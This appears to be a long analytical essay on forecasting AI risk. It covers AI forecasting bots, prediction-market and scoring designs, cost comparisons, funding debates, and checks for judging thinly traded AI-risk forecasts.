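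Programs probably share many errors, because they read the same news and often use the same models. In a Metaculus survey of developers after the spring contest, the ten highest-scoring respondents all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. One developer included xAI's Grok because its errors differed from those of the other models.

The contest results are consistent with this. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with no clear gain as more bots joined. Larger teams did worse, which Metaculus attributes to the lower skill of the bots it added. Wilson reports that in summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, compared with −0.3 for the top ten.

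Copies of the same AI system can't create a market by themselves. If they all think a contract is worth 60 cents, none will sell it for less or pay more, so they have no reason to trade with each other. If a sponsor subsidises a market maker to trade with them, the first copy moves the price to 60 cents and the rest have no reason to trade. The sponsor gets one system's forecast, which it could have bought directly.

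### AI forecasts of AI

Programs have forecast some subjects badly, including AI. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it did. A single 5% event is weak evidence of poor forecasting, and some experts Alexander spoke to doubt that forecasting AI poses a special problem.

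Forecasting programs could still underestimate AI because of how they work. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice helps on most questions, since about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest resolved to "no", but it could mislead a program where change is fast. Models' training data also leaves out recent AI systems. The version of o3 that Lu tested dates from April 2025, but its training data ended in May 2024, so its only information about newer systems came from search results.

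Decisions about AI risk often depend on conditional questions, such as how likely a serious accident would be if governments required safety tests. AI systems can answer these without a market that refunds bets when the condition isn't met. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected the systems to improve gradually on such questions, and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

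Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. Governments might require safety tests because they had seen signs of danger, and accidents would then be more common where tests were required, even if the tests prevented some. The institute is studying this distinction with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Nobody can replay the real world, so a program that does well in the game might still be wrong about the effects of an AI policy.

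Alexander also asked two programs about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's program put the chance at 1% and Preseen's at 2.2%. Alexander, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, did not lose hope, because superforecasters are tested mainly on ordinary short-term questions. That is a fair reason to doubt the forecasts, but it would apply equally to a forecast of 40%.

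## Designing forecasting systems for AI risk

A program can forecast almost any AI risk for a few dollars, but a sponsor who wants good forecasts also needs a way to reward accuracy. Which rewards will work depends on when the question resolves and who decides the answer. Questions about AI risk fall into four types.

| Type of question | Example | Who decides the answer | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
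| Near and measurable | The best score on a named benchmark next December, or the number of incidents in a public database | Anyone who can read the published figure | AI forecasts, then a poll or a small subsidised market |
| Near, but a matter of judgement | Whether a model deceived its testers | Named judges | A poll on what the judges will say, with only a random few cases investigated |
| Distant | Whether AI does most scientific research by 2045 | Somebody, in two decades | Predicting a trusted group's answer, plus nearer questions that bear on the distant one |
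| Never payable | Whether humans are extinct by 2100 | Nobody, if it happens | Predicting a trusted group's answer, with no bets on the outcome |

Measurable questions that resolve soon suit most designs, because forecasters get their scores quickly and traders give up little interest on the money they stake. But a count of AI incidents can rise because companies report more of them, even if no more occur, so a question about that count should name the database and say which entries qualify.

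When the answer to a question is a matter of judgement, forecasts depend on how forecasters expect the judges to rule as well as on the facts. Murphy and colleagues asked the expert panel LEAP what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and first reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. The two can differ. A panellist who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should answer 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%. A sponsor who wants forecasters' own probabilities of an outcome should ask for them separately.

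### Why bets on extinction fail

Like Metaculus's points, a contract that pays $1 if humans are extinct by 2100 offers winnings that nobody could spend. Its price would stay near zero whatever the risk. A subsidy would not help, because traders could spend it only if humans survived.

A prepaid bet avoids this problem by paying the person worried about catastrophe first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

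The bet is a loan that Yudkowsky does not have to repay if the world ends, so its terms depend on interest rates as well as beliefs. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to $129 in 13 years. The bet would then be worth taking only if he put the chance of doom above about 35%, where his expected repayment is 65% of $200, or $130. If he could earn 5%, a 6% chance would be enough. An observer who sees only the terms of the bet therefore can't tell which of these probabilities is closer to his own.

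Small risks are even harder to price. In the XPT, experts forecast a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters forecast 0.38%. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, that gap would change the annual interest rate by less than 0.04 percentage points. A lender's doubts about being repaid would easily outweigh that difference. The borrower could deposit the repayment in advance, but would then have no money to spend before a possible extinction, which was the point of the bet.

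### Predicting a trusted group

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying forecasters for predicting each other. Their method works as follows.

1. The sponsor recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Each person predicts the median answer of the other team.
3. When both teams have finished, each person receives a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.
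4. The sponsor uses the combined answers as the forecast.

The sponsor can pay out the same week because nobody has to wait for the event. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why the answers might be accurate. If forecasters expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

But forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other could also converge on an answer that takes no work. Karger and his co-authors imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three agree. If each expects the others to give a particular answer, even zero, none of them gains by giving a different one. The problem disappears if all three know that at least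 one of them always does the serious modelling, because the others can then match that person's answer only by doing it too.

This solution assumes that careful people reach the same answer, but the XPT's participants disagreed about extinction. An expert who puts the risk at 3%, but is paid for matching superforecasters, has an incentive to report something close to their 0.38%. The sponsor therefore partly determines the forecast by choosing which group participants are paid to match, so it should run the exercise with more than one reference group.

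Karger and his co-authors tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, all of which resolved within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes based on accuracy, another competed for the same prizes based on how closely they matched a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third was unscored and entered a random draw. The table gives each group's median error relative to the unscored group's average, in standard deviations, so a more negative number is better.

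| Group | People | Error of central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters, scored on the outcome | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People scored on how well they predicted superforecasters' forecasts made central forecasts as accurate as those of people scored on outcomes. When participants also had to say how uncertain they were, the group scored on outcomes did slightly better (*p* = 0.03). Both groups clearly beat people who had no incentive to be accurate.

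The experiment is good evidence that people will work to match an expert panel. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction, because the superforecasters were themselves competing to predict real outcomes, so anyone trying to match them had to think about oil prices and the weather. On a question that never resolves, the reference group can't win a prize for accuracy, and each team's only financial reason to study the subject is the belief that the other team is studying it.

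### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction needs no trusted group. It pays ordinary participants when their answers agree, but adjusts the payments so that they can't earn money by all giving the same answer to every question. One version pays a person for agreeing with a randomly chosen partner on the same question, then subtracts a penalty if their answers to two *different* questions agree.

Suppose people can answer only "likely" or "unlikely", and each person earns $1 for matching another person's answer on the same question but loses $1 for matching an answer on a different question. If everyone always says "likely", each person earns $1, loses $1, and ends with nothing. If honest people agree 80% of the time on the same question but only 50% of the time on different ones, each earns 30 cents on average. Honest answers earn more because two people who study the same question tend to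 find the same evidence.

*The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (Mandal, Radanović and Parkes, 2020) tested this version on 891 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers forecast 18 questions about sport, politics, the economy and entertainment over one week in October 2018. One group received money for accuracy at the end of the week, another received daily payments for agreement, and a third received both. A fourth group received money for accuracy and saw each day how their agreement scores ranked.

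Daily payments for agreement got people to return more often and revise their forecasts more, but didn't clearly improve the forecasts. The four groups' average final scores ranged from 0.717 to 0.726 (higher is better), and the differences could easily be due to chance. Someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.75, which is better than the average in every group. Mandal and his co-authors recommend daily rankings without payment and expect them to help more on longer questions, which they did not test.

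Peer prediction could keep a panel interested in a question that takes a year to resolve, but it is a poor choice for questions about human extinction. The sponsor needs many similar questions to estimate how often honest answers agree. Mandal and his co-authors took their estimates from old Good Judgment Project forecasts, and no such archive exists for extinction. Peer prediction also rewards forecasters as much for a mistake they all share as for the correct answer.

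### Linking near events to distant ones

A conditional tree breaks a distant question into branches that depend on nearer events. Suppose a panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%. The sponsor then asks about something that could happen by 2030, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers and evading removal for a month. The panel gives that event a 20% chance. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 9% if the event happens and 1.5% if it doesn't, and the parts add up to the original forecast:

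0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 3%

By 2030 the sponsor can score the 20% forecast and adopt the forecast for whichever branch occurred. The arithmetic also helps with choosing questions, because a good question is one whose answer would change the catastrophe forecast a lot. Here the typical change (the square root of the average squared change) is 3 percentage points. A question about a benchmark result would be much easier to write, but it could be far less useful. If the result had an even chance of happening, and would put the catastrophe forecast at 3.2% if it did and 2.8% if it didn't, the typical change would be only 0.2 points and the panel would learn almost nothing.

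There is some evidence that benchmark questions are this uninformative. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, wrote in a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that the participants' disagreement about AI's impact did not depend on progress on the tournament's benchmarks. Better branches probably concern what AI systems do when nobody is supervising them, and those questions need judges to resolve them.

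The final step of a tree can't be verified. If the AI system does copy itself, the panel's forecast should rise to 9%, but nobody will be able to check whether 9% is right. Panellists may also change their minds about the branches once they see how the event happened. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) suggests scoring people on how well they predict each other's views on such matters, including which questions are most informative and which measures would reduce the risk most. This gives panellists a reason to choose branches carefully, though the scores still depend on the reference group, as in reciprocal scoring.

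### Investigating a random few

Judges can't spend a day on every suspicious transcript, so a sponsor can ask forecasters what the judges would conclude about each one, then have the judges investigate a few chosen at random. Forecasters don't know which cases will be chosen, so they have a reason to forecast every one carefully. SCORE used the same idea for replications.

*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small trial. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution and spent three minutes on a first estimate of each. Nineteen forecasters, recruited mainly through a mailing list, predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. She then investigated eight randomly chosen claims from the ten.

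The forecasters' average prediction had a logarithmic score of about −0.5, roughly what someone gets for giving a 60% or 70% chance to something that turns out true. Her own three-minute estimates scored around −4. A group of online workers did about as badly, though they had less information and didn't know whose conclusions they were predicting.

The method is attractive because only a small share of claims needs checking, but the trial checked eight of ten. Forecasters could expect a verdict on most claims, so the trial didn't test whether they would work as hard if the rate were 5%. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' sources, with their opinions removed, before reaching her conclusions, and this may have brought her answers closer to theirs.

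The organisers also estimated that a forecast from the group cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. At those prices, forecasting 100 claims and having her check five would cost as much as 125 of her investigations, so it would be cheaper to have her investigate all 100. The method saves money only if forecasts cost much less than investigations. That now seems achievable, since most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim, and forecasting programs cost a few dollars. The method can also make sense when the expert has no time for more investigations.

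Random checks suit a poll better than a market. Suppose a sponsor promises in advance to check exactly ten of 100 cases, chosen at random. Traders who hold contracts on only two or three cases will probably see none of them checked. If everyone in a poll forecasts all 100 cases, they all get a score based on the same ten.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

A forecast conditional on a policy can badly misstate the policy's effect, because governments tend to act when they are worried. Suppose a government might require safety tests for AI. Next year will be either alarming or calm, and the tests would reduce the risk of a serious accident by a quarter in either case.

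| | Alarming year | Calm year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this kind of year | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the government requires tests | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of an accident without tests | 40% | 4% |
| Chance of an accident with tests | 30% | 3% |

There is a 31% chance that the government requires safety tests, and most of that chance comes from alarming years. A perfect forecaster would therefore put the chance of an accident at 24% if the government requires tests and 7% if it doesn't. Anyone who read these forecasts as cause and effect would conclude that tests more than triple the risk. In fact, the risk would be 11.1% if the government always required tests and 14.8% if it never did.

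Karger and colleagues make the same point about mask mandates, which were most likely where COVID-19 was worst. They suggest asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy *immediately*, with everything else unchanged, and comparing the answer with an ordinary forecast. This removes most of the confusion, but the ordinary forecast already includes the chance that the government will act anyway. In the example, the ordinary forecast is 12.3%, so the comparison would capture only 1.2 percentage points of the tests' 3.7-point effect. Also asking what would happen without the policy recovers the full effect.

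Nobody can observe both what happens with a policy and what would have happened without it, so forecasts of a policy's effect need something like reciprocal scoring. Karger and his co-authors had two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimate US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies. They report that the forecasters' estimates converged and that their recommendations held up in hindsight. The convergence is weak evidence, because the forecasters earned prizes for agreeing.

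Making some decisions at random would allow a real test of forecasts about their effects. An AI company could randomly choose which of its minor releases get an extra week of testing, then score the forecasts against what followed. Treaties can't be decided at random, so forecasts about their effects couldn't be tested this way.

### What 100 questions would cost

Suppose a sponsor wants forecasts on 100 questions for a year. At four hours per question and $75 an hour, writing the questions and making routine rulings on their outcomes costs $30,000 under every design. The table gives the separate cost of the forecasts.

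| Design | Assumptions | Cost for 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small LMSR subsidy | *b* of $1,443 per question | At most $100,000, and about $28,000 if traders move every price from 50% to a correct 80% |
| Large LMSR subsidy | *b* of $10,400 per question | At most $721,000, and about $200,000 for the same corrections |
| Paid panel | 25 forecasters, half an hour each per question, $100 an hour | $125,000 |
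| Open tournament | $25,000 in prizes and the same again for the host | $50,000 |
| AI forecasts | Three programs, updated every quarter, $8 a forecast | $9,600 |

The small subsidy offers a trader about $278 for correcting a price from 50% to 80%, enough to pay for an afternoon of reading but not for an experiment.

The panel's cost depends mainly on how long forecasters spend on each question. Superforecasters in Karger and his co-authors' experiment took a median of about 13 minutes per question, so allowing half an hour each leaves time for updates. Academic forecasters sometimes accept much less. The Social Science Prediction Platform pays panellists $200 for completing roughly 15 to 25 surveys in six months, with a $300 bonus for the most accurate, according to its *About the Forecasting Panel*. At around $10 a survey, 25 people would each answer 100 surveys for a total of $25,000 plus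 bonuses.

Large panels of prominent experts cost far more. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts. LEAP's first three monthly surveys contained 18 questions. At that pace, the grant comes to about $7,400 per question, six times as much as the 25-person panel. However, the grant also pays for recruiting hundreds of experts and analysing what they write.

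Prizes are often the smaller part of a tournament's cost. Metaculus offered $10,000 in prizes for a policy contest with RAND in 2025. Open Philanthropy lists grants to Metaculus of $100,000 for a single AI tournament and $11.25 million in total for developing its platform. A sponsor who uses an existing platform benefits from that spending without paying for it. A survey of volunteers needs even fewer resources. In a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the organiser of a yearly AI forecasting survey reported spending 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition.

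AI forecasts are so cheap that a sponsor should probably buy them for every question, but their quality varies. The best bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple programs came 33rd among the 54 most active entrants.

Most sponsors would do better with a mixture than with any single design. Suppose 40 of the 100 questions are near-term and measurable, 25 need judgement, 25 are distant and 10 can never pay out. The sponsor could buy AI forecasts for all 100 ($9,600) and use the panel only for the 60 outside the first group ($75,000). Splitting the panel into two teams would allow reciprocal scoring, with $10,000 in prizes. Investigating five of the 25 judgement questions would cost $6,000 if three judges each spent four hours on each question at $100 an hour. With the $30,000 for writing and routine rulings, the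 total is about $131,000.

### Disputed rulings

Before a judgement question opens, the sponsor should name the judges, publish the criteria and say what happens if the evidence is too thin to decide. Using several judges makes the rulings more reliable. If each of three judges is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority ruling will be right about 90% of the time. Judges who share a view of what counts as deception will make the same mistakes, so the sponsor should choose people who disagree about AI risk.

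Sponsors can also test whether their judges are consistent. In the Industrial Revolution trial, Van Nostrand spent three more hours on each of two claims, and reread her notes on the others a week later, to see whether she would give the same answers. The organisers found her highly consistent. Forecasters need that consistency to predict a judge's rulings, though it doesn't prove the rulings are right.

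### Private laboratory information

Some of the most useful evidence about AI risk, such as test results for unreleased models and records of near misses, is known only inside AI companies. An open market would give employees an incentive to trade on it. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another team's forecast, would instead give an employee who knows about a failed safety test an incentive to ignore it if the other team doesn't know.

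Karger and his co-authors answer that large teams rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument holds for an obscure article but not for a secret, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding however many of them look.

A sponsor could instead give both teams the same confidential documents under a legal agreement, or have an auditor with access to the company's records judge the outcomes. AI programs may make this easier. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive expects policy researchers to upload confidential documents to these programs, and says decision-makers consider this especially important.

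### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of danger may lead people to prevent it. Suppose a company's model has a 40% chance of causing a serious incident. If the published forecast is above 25%, the company will add safeguards that reduce the chance to 10%. No published forecast can then be right, because any forecast above 25% lowers the chance to 10% and any other forecast leaves it at 40%.

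A forecaster's warning can lead a company to add safeguards that prevent the harm, and the forecaster then gets a bad score for a useful warning. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing two probabilities, such as 40% without the safeguards and 10% with them, and the sponsor can score whichever one applies. The sponsor also has to record whether the company added the safeguards, since a year without an incident looks the same whether the safeguards worked or the warning was wrong.

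### A named decision-maker

Many forecasting platforms struggled to find people who would act on their forecasts, so a new system should start with someone who has a decision to make. Before forecasting begins, that person can write down what probability would change their decision. Suppose delaying a release costs a company $2 million and would prevent a serious incident that costs $50 million. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of an incident is above 4%. If every plausible forecast lies between 10% and 20%, the company should delay the release and spend its forecasting money on another question.

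Funders have started to ask for forecasts that are relevant to decisions. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a 2026 call for AI forecasting tools from the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, notes that few people would act differently if a candidate's chance of winning an election rose from 45% to 60%. It favours forecasts of what would follow from a particular policy, though these are the hardest to score.

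### Who pays in 2026, and whether they should

Coefficient Giving has been among the largest donors to forecasting. It planned to give $8–10 million through the call for AI tools, then announced in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer projects. The fund became inactive on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI.

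Some of the money has moved to related work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Only part of that grant counts as money for forecasting, because Epoch AI mainly measures trends in AI. Those measurements give forecasters data and published figures to settle questions. EA Funds, another grantmaker, lists forecasting among the areas its new Transformative AI Fund will support. Consultancies such as the Swift Centre earn most of their income from organisations that want forecasts for their own decisions.

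*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues against these grants. The critic, who was the top-ranked forecaster on the play-money site Manifold for about a year, estimates that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, have spent close to $100 million on forecasting. In the critic's view, this spending has not demonstrably improved any decisions, whereas donations to other causes have freed hens from cages and saved lives from malaria. The critic adds that if forecasts were useful, most of the money would go to forecasting teams or to subsidies for important questions instead of platforms and tools.

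The people who replied conceded a good deal. A representative of the Swift Centre agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money, and that most of it had gone to platforms and research when it should have gone to helping people make decisions. Like Whitaker and Mazlish, an employee of Founders Pledge, a charity that has made forecasting grants, doubted that further gains in precision were worth funding. The employee thought forecasting helped mostly by making an organisation write clear questions and air its disagreements.

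The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive defended its work more firmly, writing that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. In one public example, the XPT partly inspired Coefficient Giving to fund better AI benchmarks. The chief executive also admitted being "underwhelmed" by how well experts and superforecasters had predicted AI capabilities.

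Outsiders can't assess confidential successes, and the people reporting them depend on the grants in question. But the critic's standard is hard for any research organisation to meet, since think tanks rarely prove that they changed a decision. A fairer test would compare similar decisions made with and without forecasts. One researcher who replied to the critic was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions.

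## How to read an AI forecast that rests on little

Most people who come across an AI forecast see a percentage in a news story or a chatbot's answer and have to decide how much to trust it. Many of these forecasts are sparse, meaning they rest on few forecasters, little money or few updates. A sparse forecast can still be good, since a few dozen superforecasters can beat hundreds of ordinary forecasters, but readers need some way to tell how wrong it could be.

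### Seven checks

The order of these checks matters, because a forecast of the wrong event is useless however many people made it.

1. Read the exact resolution text. A contract's title is often broader than its rules. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays if OpenAI *announces* that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), whether or not anyone agrees. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that traders now have a slang word for people who predict an event correctly and lose on a technicality.
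2. Count the separate, active forecasters. A list of traders includes people who bet once and never came back. The rest read much of the same news. If the errors of 14 forecasters have a correlation of 0.3, they are worth about three independent ones.
3. Find the date of the last real update. A website can refresh a price every hour although nobody has traded for days.
4. Find out how much money would move the current price. Total volume doesn't show this. On an order book, the useful figure is the value of the offers within a few cents of the price. With an LMSR, it depends on *b*.
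5. Work out how long traders have to wait. Lost interest hardly affects a three-month price, but it can hold a ten-year one far too high.
6. Look for a track record on similar questions. If 20 comparable contracts had traded at 12% and none had paid, that result would be seven times as likely with a true chance of 3% as with 12%. No such collection exists for AI disasters.
7. Trace where each figure came from. In July 2026 ChatGPT began to show Kalshi's odds for World Cup matches, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*, so a chatbot's figure may be a market's price repeated. Manifold (2025) let people bet on whether Metaculus's estimated date for AGI, then May 2033, would move to before 2030. The price of that bet is not a second opinion on when AGI will arrive.

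### A ten-year contract at 12%

A hypothetical contract pays $1 if an AI system causes at least 100,000 deaths by the end of 2036. The price is 12 cents, 14 people have traded, and a sponsor runs an LMSR with a liquidity parameter, *b*, of $200.

The wording is a problem because judges would have to decide whether an AI system "caused" a pandemic that a person started with its help. But most traders would survive such a disaster and could collect their winnings. That is less clear for Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which stood at 5% with seven traders in March 2025. A commenter there pointed out that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. The contract could therefore pay out only in the rarer cases where Manifold is still running.

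Under the LMSR, raising the price of the invented contract from 12 to 30 cents costs

200 · ln(0.88 / 0.70) ≈ $46

and the buyer gets about 229 contracts. The $46 is also the most the buyer can lose. Someone who wants to push the price back down has to put up about $183 to win that $46, and would have to wait ten years for it. In a bank account at 4%, $183 would earn $88 over the same period. Even a trader who knew that no disaster was coming would do better to leave the price alone, unless they expected to sell early.

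The original price is hardly more informative. If traders can earn 4% elsewhere and their stakes earn nothing, a price of 12 cents is consistent with any true chance from 0 to about 18%. The price is therefore no evidence against a chance of 1%, though it is some evidence against a chance of 40%, provided that somebody who thinks the chance is that high is watching the market.

### How long a push lasts

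The economist Joseph Stiglitz, a critic of DARPA's planned Middle East market, warned in 2003 that a market with few participants could create a false sense of security or of alarm. But in a 2004 review, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that attempts at manipulation had little visible effect on prices after a short transition. The economist Colin Camerer had bet on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled the bets minutes later, and their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes.

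Racetrack bettors have to decide quickly and may broadly agree on what the odds should be. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested markets much more like the ones that produce AI forecasts. They chose 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold, the play-money site, with an average of 27 traders each. They placed bets that raised the price by five percentage points in some markets, picked at random, and lowered it by five in others, and they left the rest alone. No bet cost more than 200 points, which Manifold sold for $2.

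| Time since the bets | Gap between raised and lowered prices | Share of the push that traders had undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half the effect of a $2 bet was still there two months later. Manifold's prices are well calibrated overall, so a single small market can be off by this much even on a site with a good general record.

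After a week, traders had undone 33% of the push in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in markets with fewer. They had undone 47% where the same question also appeared on Metaculus and 23% where it didn't. Chance could explain either difference (*p* = 0.06 and 0.10), but both fit Rasooly and Rozzi's model, in which traders treat the price as evidence. Somebody who sees a contract rise from 40% to 45% may conclude that the buyer knew something, and an outside forecast gives them another figure to go by.

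Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 Manifold markets where traders could exchange their winnings for dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of about $16. The gap between raised and lowered prices narrowed but was still visible on each of the six days after the bets. The sample was too small to show whether real money speeds up the correction.

The price of a ten-year AI contract is probably easier to push than any of these. Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions that would resolve after 2025 because such long questions are less typical of other platforms, but they acknowledged that these markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. They also bet only once in each market, while a determined manipulator could keep buying. But they suspect that a very large push looks less credible, so traders might resist a jump from 12% to 30% more than one from 12% to 17%,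 which would cost about $12.

Hanson and the economist Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make prices more accurate, because the money a manipulator stands to lose attracts better-informed traders. That works only if those traders can win enough to make it worthwhile, and here they would collect $46 in 2036. A reader can get some protection from the price chart. If the price jumped on a day with no relevant news, the price before the jump may be the better guide. Averaging the last few weeks of prices won't correct for manipulation that lasts for months.

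### Combining it with other forecasts

Suppose a panel of forecasters with good records puts the chance of the same disaster at 3%, and a reader who has studied the subject puts it at 6%. One way to combine these figures with the market's 12% is to average their log-odds:

*L* = Σ *w*ᵢ · ln(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)), and the combined probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*))

where the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. The log-odds are −1.99 for the market, −3.48 for the panel and −2.75 for the reader. With weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, *L* is −2.96, which gives 4.9%.

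Log-odds suit small probabilities because they respond to ratios. If the panel had said 0.3% instead of 3%, a tenfold drop, an equally weighted average of the three percentages would fall only from 7% to 6.1%, while the log-odds average would fall from 6.1% to 2.9%. But a single forecast of 0% makes the log-odds average zero, whatever the other forecasts are, so it's sensible to set a minimum above 0%.

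| Weight on market, panel and reader | Combined forecast | Combined forecast if someone pushes the market to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 60%, 40% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| One-third each | 6.1% | 8.6% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 8.0% | 14.8% |

No formula gives the right weights, but the checks narrow them down. It's hard to justify a 60% weight for a price that $46 can move so far, and even 20% is generous. It also helps if readers write down their own estimate before they look at the price, because a reader who reached 6% by lowering the market's 12% would be counting the market twice. The Good Judgment Project's formula would then move the combined figure further from 50%, but that step assumes that the forecasters hold different evidence, which is doubtful if all three have read the same reports.

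The weights are a matter of judgement, so a range is better than a single figure of 4.9%. Reasonable weights give 4% to 8%, and the sources range from 3% to 12%. A single figure can hide even wider disagreement. The LessWrong essay *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports a 50% Metaculus forecast that an extreme AI disaster, if one happened, would wipe out most of humanity. The lower and upper quantiles of the individual forecasts were 15% and 87.5%.

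A range also shows whether the uncertainty affects the decision. If a precaution is worth its cost whenever the chance of disaster is above 2%, every row of the table supports it. If the threshold is 6%, the decision depends on the weights, and better evidence would be worth paying for.

### Three forecasts from 2026

24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) repeated a price that Polymarket had posted on 10 October, so the post and the article count as one forecast. The article told investors that the figure carries weight because it "reflects actual dollars at risk", but didn't say how much money was at risk, how many people had traded or what the market's rules were. Without the rules, readers can't tell how far share prices would have to fall to count as the bubble having "burst". The article nevertheless turned the price into a 94% chance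 that "the AI trade holds". The interest that traders lose while their money is tied up could explain only about one of the six percentage points over 82 days.

Averaging that 6% with the odds in a private bet would be misleading. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of 16.67%. Their crash requires two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, so AI shares could halve without a crash under these terms. The odds also come from only two people, and imply only that one thought the chance was at least 16.67% and the other thought it was at most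 that.

Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027 looks better supported. In early June, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* listed it at 12%, with $78,000 in total trading. But in May, Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* had listed it at 14%, with just $10 traded in the previous 24 hours. Similar contracts stood at 15% on Solflare in April and at 12% in Manifold's *AI singularity props* in March. These prices confirm each other less than they seem to, because the first two are for the same contract and traders on any of the sites can look up prices on the others.

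The June price also goes out of date quickly. If the 12% was right and the chance was the same every day, the remaining chance would be about 1.6% by 5 December, with 26 days to go. Even a correct price would forecast an announcement by OpenAI, which depends on what the company wants to claim as well as on what its models can do.

The weakest of the three comes from a market that runs until 2100. In April, Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had eight traders and OpenAI at 24%. By May it had nine traders and OpenAI at 48%, after only 50 more points of trading. The 13 answers added up to 365%, although under the main rule only one organisation can win, so the prices can't all be probabilities. Scrooge McDuck, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, wrote that Manifold's extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls", and a poll of nine people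 deserves almost no weight.

### What interest rates can add

The market for US government bonds is much deeper than a prediction market, and nobody can move its yields with $46. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed using the bond market to forecast transformative AI, which they define as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction.

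People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have almost none. In both cases they lend less and borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the standard model, the rate is roughly

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

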